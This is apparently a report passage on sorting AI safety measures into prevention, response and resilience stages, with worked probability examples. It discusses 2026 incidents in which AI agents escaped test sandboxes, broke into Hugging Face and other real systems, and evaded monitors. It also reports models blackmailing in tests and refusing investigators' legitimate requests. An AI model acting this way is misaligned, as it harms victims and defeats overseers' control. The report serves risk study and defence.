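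Incident reporting is one of the less certain placements, and published lists disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues put the reporting of cyber incidents under adaptation to future shocks, while Bernardi and colleagues list shared reporting as a remedy for loss of control. They can both be right, because the stage depends on how quickly the report arrives. A report lowers g if it reaches cloud companies within an hour, while a system's copies are still running on their servers, but one that comes out three months later can only help prevent the next incident. Someone who knows the reporting deadline can therefore choose a more definite placement than the one in the table.

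### Monitoring

In the worked example, the onset was the moment an agent gets loose, and the monitor was mainly a response measure. Suppose the map-maker moves the onset to the moment the agent has gained substantial resources. As in the previous section, a quarter of loose agents get that far, and 40 per cent of those cause a global catastrophe. The monitor still stops 40 agents before they get out, leaving 160 loose, of which 40 would reach the new onset. If its later alarms let staff stop half of those 40 in time, 20 reach the onset and eight cause a global catastrophe.

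| Onset | c without monitor | c with monitor | g without monitor | g with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets loose | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The agent has gained substantial resources | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the later onset, the monitor counts only as prevention. It lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.008 in both rows, so the choice of onset changes its label but not its usefulness. If a map lists monitoring without stating the onset, readers cannot tell which layer the monitoring strengthens.

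A monitor's stage also depends on what happens after the alarm. Bengio and colleagues list several ways a deployer can respond to a risk, including recording it, filtering harmful content, flagging abnormal activity and shutting the system down. Unlike a filter or a shutdown, a record changes nothing until somebody reads it and acts. If that takes three weeks, the record may count as response rather than prevention, or it may come too late for either. It helps to include the action in the measure's row, for instance "a monitor that suspends an agent when it probes the sandbox", which is plainly prevention if the onset is defined as the agent's escape.

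### Theft and escape

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Weight security acts at different stages depending on who is trying to move the weights.

Bengio and colleagues discuss it as protection against theft and leaks. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer. On the pandemic path, a group might gain access to a capable model through theft long before anyone falls ill, so preventing theft lowers c.

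On the other path, the system itself moves the weights. An agent can send commands to other companies' computers while its weights stay on the developer's machines. It is then already operating outside the developer's control, so the onset has passed, but the developer can still stop it by switching off the machines that hold its weights. If the agent copies its weights to a rented server, the developer can no longer stop it this way. Weight security in this case protects the developer's ability to end the incident, and it lowers g. It would be prevention only if copying its weights out were the agent's first step outside the developer's control.

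A limit on how much data can leave a data centre might hinder both a thief stealing model weights and an AI agent trying to send them out, but placing the limit at each of these two stages requires separate evidence. A thief has to break in, whereas the agent starts inside and may have legitimate access to many of the developer's tools. A test in which hired hackers fail to reach the weights therefore provides little evidence about whether the agent could send them out.

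### Deterrence

Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment and strong resilience would deter an AI system from trying to seize control, because the system would be less certain of succeeding. If so, a shutdown arrangement would lower c as well as g, and might never need to be used.

Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an attacker expect to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes an attacker expect to suffer for the attack. Penalties deter by punishment and do nothing about an outbreak already under way, so they are only prevention. A shutdown arrangement deters by denial, but only if the system knows about it, believes it would work and takes that into account. Its effect on a system that is already loose doesn't depend on these conditions, so response is the safer main placement.

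Deterrence also does nothing about accidents. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately undermines its overseers, from accidental loss of control, in which, for instance, many AI agents compete for resources faster than people can follow. Accidental loss of control involves no plan that anyone could discourage, but an automatic cut-off would still help.

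Even a system that does plan might respond to a good shutdown arrangement by waiting to act until it thinks it could survive a shutdown. It would then make fewer attempts, but those would be harder to stop. As with DNA screening, c would fall and g would rise even though the arrangement was no worse. Gruetzemacher argues for deterrence but does not test it, so it is safer to list deterrence in the second column without a number.

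### Food reserves and effects on other stages

Food reserves can belong to two stages. Stored food lowers e because people need to eat after a global disaster. Gruetzemacher also gives reserves a role in containment. The most drastic containment measures in that framework shut down power and production, which could itself be a catastrophe. Leaders are more likely to order the shutdown in time if they know that people will still have food and medicine, so the reserves would lower g even if nobody used them.

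On the misaligned-system path, this second role could be the larger one. Stored food keeps people alive while they try to regain control, but it can't restore control by itself. The reserves are more clearly a resilience measure on the pandemic path, where survivors mainly need to outlast the disease and the breakdown that follows.

A measure can also do harm at another stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the disease's spread but may also slow research on a treatment that would make it survivable. In that case the restrictions lower g and raise e. The column for the second stage should record harms as well as benefits, because otherwise the map will show only the benefits of each measure.

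### Signs of a bad placement

One placement error visible in the finished map is a measure listed in two columns and counted as two layers. Human oversight appears in two tables in the report by Bengio and colleagues. One lists it as a technical safeguard, in which people review or override a system's decisions, and the other as a resilience measure, in which people keep critical functions going when AI systems fail. Copying both entries into the map would show one layer that stops an error and another that deals with its results, but if the same overworked operator does both jobs, there is only one layer. A simple check is to remove the measure from every column and see what remains in each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that the same organisations and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery.

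The second stages listed in the table above are easy to misuse in the same way. For example, shutdown arrangements are listed under response, with prevention as a second stage. If the shutdown order doesn't work, it won't stop a loose system, nor will it deter a system that has discovered it doesn't work. The second stage is a reason to value the measure more, but it doesn't count as a separate layer of protection.

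Another error is to fill a column only with plans. A response column might hold an incident protocol, a list of emergency contacts and a proposal for new legal powers. A plan changes g only if somebody has the staff, equipment and authority to carry it out, though all of these may be worth having, and preparing them in advance doesn't count against them. Gruetzemacher contrasts circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, with escalating measures against a hostile system, which need authorisation at the level of national security. A circuit-breaker lowers g from the day an operator installs it, but escalating measures don't change g if nobody has the power to order them. For each entry, the map-maker can ask who would do what in the first hour, and with which equipment. Entries without an answer belong on the map as "planned" and don't change the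 numbers yet.

The last error is including a measure that changes no transition. The *International AI Safety Report* lists watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark a picture or text as AI-made, among its technical safeguards, but they change nothing on either of the two paths. They may matter a great deal on a path about faked evidence or election fraud, and would then belong on that map. Watermarks may also seem to change nothing because the path is missing a condition. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a catastrophe is harder to contain when people trust each other less. If faked health warnings could keep people from cooperating during an outbreak, the map-maker should add public trust to the conditions and then place watermarks under response.

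Some measures fit no single transition because they help with almost all of them. *AI Safety Interventions* includes building up the community of safety researchers, which may improve many of the measures that stop particular agents or viruses, though it stops none itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe underlying risk factors that weaken many defences at once. A regional war, for example, may never threaten humanity's survival by itself but can make countries less willing to cooperate on anything else. Measures that reduce such factors may slightly lower each of c, g and e. Putting these broad measures in one column hides most of their value, while putting them in all three makes every layer look fuller than it is. It is better to list them separately beside the map and note which measures they support.

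## Measures that keep a dangerous system or use from arising

Half of the 22 measures sorted above are mainly preventive, and AI developers carry out most of those. The evidence that these measures lower c varies a lot in quality. Researchers have run controlled experiments on alignment training and on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but much of the other evidence comes from companies' reports on their own models.

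### Alignment training

A developer first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then trains it further with examples of good behaviour and rewards for it. Alignment training is part of this second phase. It acts on the first transition of the misaligned-system path, in which training produces a system with an unintended aim. But developers can train on only a small sample of the situations a system will meet, and a real chance to escape is unlikely to be among them. So c falls only if the good behaviour carries over to new situations.

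In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this carry-over in Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It took the harmful action in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant's answers also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

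All of that data resembled the test. The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

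In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefit of the documents survived later training with rewards. A finding from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) may help to explain this. Two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

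Training a system on near-copies of a test can mislead anyone estimating c. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer can therefore push a test score close to zero without making the system much safer, and the test is then useless for detecting danger.

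AI can now do some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the approach needs a benchmark for every failure, and a system that hid its aims well enough would pass it.

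*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, is more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole. It warns that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues conflict with this less than they seem to, because they showed only that certain kinds of training carry over to certain tests, mostly in Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and they did not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

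Incidents in 2026 give some support to the more pessimistic view. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so presumably on this one too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this case and the intrusions during the company's own tests to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

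Such behaviour seems to be rare elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later searched 481 million transcripts and found four intrusions into real systems, one more than it had first disclosed, and nothing else as severe. But the first scan flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for signs of internet access, so the model probably had no opportunity to break into real systems in most of the rest. Whether the rate of nine in 43 or four in 481 million matters for c depends on how often people will put capable agents into situations like the British test.

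### Removing hazardous knowledge

A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen can't be tricked into giving instructions for it. A developer can filter the relevant texts out of the training data or try to erase the knowledge after training (unlearning). The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Other safeguards in such models are relatively easy to remove.

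Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have shown (9.5 of 57.5 points), and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

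One would expect filtering to have a modest effect here. A model that can write and repair software already has many of the skills needed to break into it, and few developers would want to remove those skills. Making a pathogen may depend more on specialised knowledge, in which case filtering would work better, but the Kimi result is not evidence of that. Filtering also does not help against texts that the model can look up online or that the user pastes in.

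Unlearning may also hide knowledge rather than remove it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a standing critique of unlearning, a paper that calls existing evaluations of the method inconclusive. Anthropic has published work on a different approach, modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules of the model. A developer could switch the modules on for a vetted vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

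### Testing before release

Testing a model doesn't change it, so a test lowers c only if the developer fixes, restricts or holds back a model that does badly. Anyone mapping safety measures therefore needs to know which result would make the developer act.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

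*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results for the newer model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

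Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher score would have changed it. The scores go up a little with every model. One day somebody will find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of test would reveal it in advance. The objection is serious because a company can move a threshold that depends on judgement a little each time without anyone noticing.

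Behavioural tests were more encouraging. When placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, the model in the British incident. These figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of this improvement may not carry over to real use, since models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

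Outside evaluators depend on what the developer shows them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 through a programming interface and received some further information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR refers readers to a later assessment, for which it had much more internal information. Mowshowitz reports that this assessment estimated the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, potentially up to three. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold in this area.

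In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests that need few resources can predict dangerous behaviour. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks that measured misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that a loss of control requires all three. Then they ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model reached a harmful goal without a monitor detecting it.

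The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. Tests like these can rank models by risk, but they can't supply a value for c, because the failures were simulated too and the researchers built each scenario around the same properties their tests had measured.

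### Refusals and restricted access

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in the model and control who uses it. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers (programs that screen exchanges with the model) block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. According to the system card for version 5.1, Fable's classifiers also block some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin. At the time, the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a trick for getting round the safeguards.

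The classifiers matter because the model's own refusals are less dependable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Much of the protection against misuse therefore comes from classifiers and customer checks that Anthropic runs.

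These measures all stop helping once another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, became public on 4 November, less than two weeks after the model's release (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

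A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this lag limits the benefit of restricting access. Suppose that once everyone can use an ability, the chance of catastrophic misuse is the same every month and adds up to 20 per cent over five years. Closed developers restrict the ability perfectly, but an open-weight model catches up after six months. Attackers then have 54 months instead of 60, and c falls from 0.2 to about 0.18.

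Restricting access to a model is more useful if defenders use the head start. Security teams with access can find flaws in important software and patch them before attackers get an equivalent model. A few months probably help less in biology, because developing a vaccine or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders takes longer than patching a program.

### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

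Keeping a model away from a would-be attacker lowers c only if the model would have made a difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial of this kind is better evidence than a written test. The Singapore Consensus reports that models have overtaken experts with doctorates on some benchmarks for biological and chemical misuse. But these benchmarks leave out the work with cells, liquids and equipment, where a beginner can fail even with perfect instructions.

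A trial that finds "no significant difference" can still miss a real one, especially if few people finish in either group. For example, if 5 of 76 people complete the tasks without AI and 10 of 77 complete them with it, the success rate nearly doubles, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant in a trial of this size. That increase would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried. The trial also provides no evidence about people with some training, who may be the most likely to succeed with help.

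The trial's other limit is its age. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* records that even in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its model could give novices such help. The two findings are compatible, since the models had more than a year to improve, but the second rests on a company's judgement of its own tests. Repeating the trial with current models would settle more than running further benchmarks.

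### Slowing development

Slower development is supposed to lower c by giving the other preventive measures time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that investing in prevention isn't enough if capabilities advance faster than prevention does.

In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision, and considers six weeks a long delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, RogerDearnaley says Anthropic is also moving a significant number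 of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay itself. A small figure is plausible because other companies keep training and Anthropic continues its research on a smaller scale.

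The estimate is a good argument against counting the delay as a slowdown of AI as a whole, but a weak argument against the delay itself, because it concerns only the date at which dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic wanted to have better security and alignment by the time it trains the model, and six weeks of such work could lower c even if the date hardly moved. Whether c falls depends on what the company gets done by January.

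Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters and notes that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

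They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A few weeks' delay, used for careful work, may help if present methods are nearly enough for much stronger systems, but it hardly affects c if the problem needs years. Good results on today's models don't settle the disagreement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

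### Relying on developers

The best argument for leaving prevention to developers is that they can act before anyone else. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they withhold it when something looks wrong. Changes they make at this stage also reach every user at once. Some improvements would also be easy, since the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Anthropic's four intrusions fit this description because they happened after someone misconfigured a test environment and connected it to the internet by mistake.

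Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if the claim is true, someone has to make sure that everyone does their job. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but most such commitments remain voluntary. The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed, even though it loses money if the model fails.

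A larger difficulty is that c covers all developers together. Suppose that four careful companies each have a 2 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance, all independent of each other. The chance that at least one starts a catastrophe is about 26 per cent. It falls to 23 per cent if all four careful companies halve their risk, and to 17 per cent if only the careless one halves its risk. Getting the least careful company to adopt ordinary safety methods may therefore reduce the combined risk more than improving the methods of the most careful one.

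In 2025, Arb Research's review found that Chinese companies often made no attempt at safety and released their weights as soon as training ended. Moonshot's filtering shows that this can change without a law, though it made the model somewhat less capable. But Bengio and colleagues think most companies will need stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. Their Singapore Consensus now treats societal resilience as a separate field of research because the growing number of incidents has shown that prevention alone isn't enough.

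### What this means for c

On the misaligned-system path, a useful definition of onset would be narrower than any escape from developers' control, such as a system that escapes during ordinary use and keeps itself running. Several models briefly escaped in 2026, all in tests with some or all of their safeguards off. If those escapes count as onset, c is already 1 and preventing a catastrophe depends entirely on the response.

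There is no observed rate for that event. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning and lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the sandbox test suggests that developers can correct a known fault quickly. That is a reason to expect a fairly small c for current models in ordinary use, but it provides little information about c for much more capable systems.

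For misuse, c depends on the weapon. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks, so prevention can at best reduce the number of attacks, and filtering has so far removed only a small part of AI's ability to help with them. A pandemic is harder to start. In mid-2025, AI helped beginners too little for a trial to detect, and making a pathogen still takes materials and manual skill.

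However, the measures that keep c down on the pandemic path could soon change. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. If open-weight models follow 3 to 12 months behind, they will have the same ability by September 2027 and may be close to it now. People could then get this help while avoiding the classifiers and customer checks at a few companies. Unless open-weight developers remove the knowledge during training, prevention would depend on people outside AI, such as the police and the suppliers who screen DNA orders.

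## Measures that stop the harm from spreading

Response begins at the onset and has five steps: people detect the incident, verify what it is, contain it, remove the threat and recover. Gruetzemacher adapts these steps from the incident-handling guide that NIST, the US standards institute, wrote for ordinary computer break-ins. They also fit a disease outbreak, with health services in place of security staff.

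| Step | Who has to act | How fast | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer, cloud companies and anyone the system attacks. In an outbreak, hospitals and laboratories | Minutes to hours for an AI agent, days for an outbreak | Monitoring of every run of the model, staff on call, tests for unfamiliar diseases |
| Verify | The developer's safety and security staff, together with the victims | Under an hour to justify pausing a test, longer for anything drastic | Complete logs, contacts at other companies, a rule for unclear cases |
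| Contain | The developer first, then cloud and network companies, then governments | Before the copies or cases outnumber what responders can handle | Shutdown tools that staff have practised with, and authority to use them |
| Remove the threat | The same organisations, and the makers of any flawed software | Before anyone lifts the containment | A list of all copies of the model and of the passwords and keys it could have taken |
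| Recover | Owners of the damaged systems, governments | Days to years | Clean backups, spare equipment, reserves |

The times in the table are rough, since nobody has yet had to contain an AI system that was spreading by itself.

### Response time and doubling time

Whether three days is a fast response depends on how quickly the harm grows. Suppose a loose AI system starts with 10 copies of itself, and cloud companies can find and delete up to 1,000 copies before new ones appear faster than they can remove them. The response works if

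detection time + verification time + containment time < D · log₂(K / N)

where D is the time the copies take to double, N is the number at the start and K is the number responders can handle. Here K / N is 100, which allows about 6.6 doublings. If the copies double once a day, responders have 6.6 days. A six-day response finds 640 copies and succeeds, while a seven-day response finds 1,280 and fails. If the copies double every six hours, the whole allowance is 40 hours.

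Slowing the system's spread helps more than expanding the capacity to delete copies. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, being able to delete ten times as many gains companies only 20 hours, the same as noticing the system 20 hours sooner. If better-patched servers and stricter payment checks lengthen the doubling time to 12 hours, responders have 80 hours instead of 40.

Growth would not stay exponential for long, because the system would run out of badly defended machines just as a disease runs out of people to infect. But the early period matters most for response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

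### How long the 2026 incidents lasted

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents is the best-documented case so far. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
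| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken over a shared server, and disconnect it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm at OpenAI starts an investigation |
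| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the model family and locked away the weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

Hugging Face, the victim, reacted much faster than OpenAI, the developer. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and several of these signals together revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents' last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They had been inside for about two and a half days, according to a passage from Hugging Face's timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July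 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the renewed escape and the alarm that started its investigation, and during the last six the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI was delayed despite receiving warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders of the July response did not realise that the agents were communicating or what this meant, although another team had seen it weeks earlier. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. The two companies made the connection three days later by comparing stolen credentials. Estimates of g should therefore count the time until somebody with authority understands an alarm, rather than the time until it goes off.

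Hugging Face had a different problem with verification. Most of the agents' recorded actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, so investigators had to pick the few important ones out of an enormous log. AI did this in hours rather than days. But the commercial models that Hugging Face first tried refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and advises others to have one ready. Refusals are a prevention measure, but here they slowed the response, and a map should record that harm in the column for second stages.

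The intrusions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for longer, in the earliest case from April to July. Once the company started looking, it found the first three within two days and told the victims on 27 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The quickest response came from a public registry of software packages, whose automatic security removed a malicious package about an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. In another case, the model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real.

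In all these incidents, the weights stayed on the developers' machines, and the agents were trying to solve a test rather than to survive. OpenAI could end its incident by switching off its own computers. The incidents are good evidence about how long detection takes, but weak evidence that anyone could contain a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on a second AI model that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. Before the incident, the monitoring focused on staff who used the models for coding and covered research work less well. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company has since used hindsight from this incident to make its monitoring better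 at finding this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes METR's external test of the system. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks with deep access and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI later wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

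The more important change may be that staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue instead. Pausing a test because of a false alarm does little harm, and the rule limits how long the verification step in the formula above can take. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

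Such rules apply only inside companies that adopt them. Somani and colleagues point out that detecting a loss of control depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that people can run and modify open-source models with hardly any oversight. A slow loss of control might also trigger no alarm. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes gradual emergence as the most likely form. Corrective measures no longer work at Level 5, the top of its severity scale, so somebody has to decide in advance which lower level calls for action. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

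### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework covers what happens after detection. Containment works by cutting an AI system off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs to operate. The order of these shutdowns matters because shutting down power harms people far more than shutting down a data centre.

The right way to stop a loss of control depends on whether it is accidental or adversarial. An accidental loss of control comes from the way systems interact and stops when something breaks the connection between them, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which people can reset quickly. A circuit-breaker should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

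If an AI system resists attempts to stop it, responders escalate step by step, with more senior officials authorising each successive step. Responders keep every restriction in place until they have checked that the system can no longer act.

Three classes limit how much damage the response itself may do:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to closing one data centre | Automatic kill switches, points where a person has to approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
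| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

As a rule of thumb, responders should move up to the next class of measures when the incident threatens about as much damage as those measures would cause. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, which is why food reserves have response as their second stage. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for this class because one false alarm would be a disaster.

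For adversarial cases, the framework also includes the system's capability and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A capable system that has only just escaped still depends on computers that people can identify, so responders have a short period when a modest measure might be enough. Once such a system has spread, Class 1 may fail, because it requires authorities to reach whatever the system runs on. Large numbers of weaker agents scattered over ordinary people's devices could also be hard to remove.

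The framework leaves out detection and verification. Gruetzemacher argues that response should still work even if both work badly, but this seems too optimistic. A Class 2 shutdown requires very high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. A poor verification system would then use up most of the time available for containment.

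The July incident was Class 0, since the two companies ended it without restricting anyone else's infrastructure. It doesn't fit clearly into either the accidental or the adversarial category. Gruetzemacher gives agents that begin to coordinate unexpectedly as an example of accidental loss of control, but OpenAI's agents also broke through barriers on purpose and found a new way out after staff had closed the old one. An on-call responder who had to pick a category before acting could easily have picked the wrong one. It would be safer to start with an automatic cut-off in every case and treat the system as an adversary until somebody shows that it isn't.

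### Removing the threat before lifting containment

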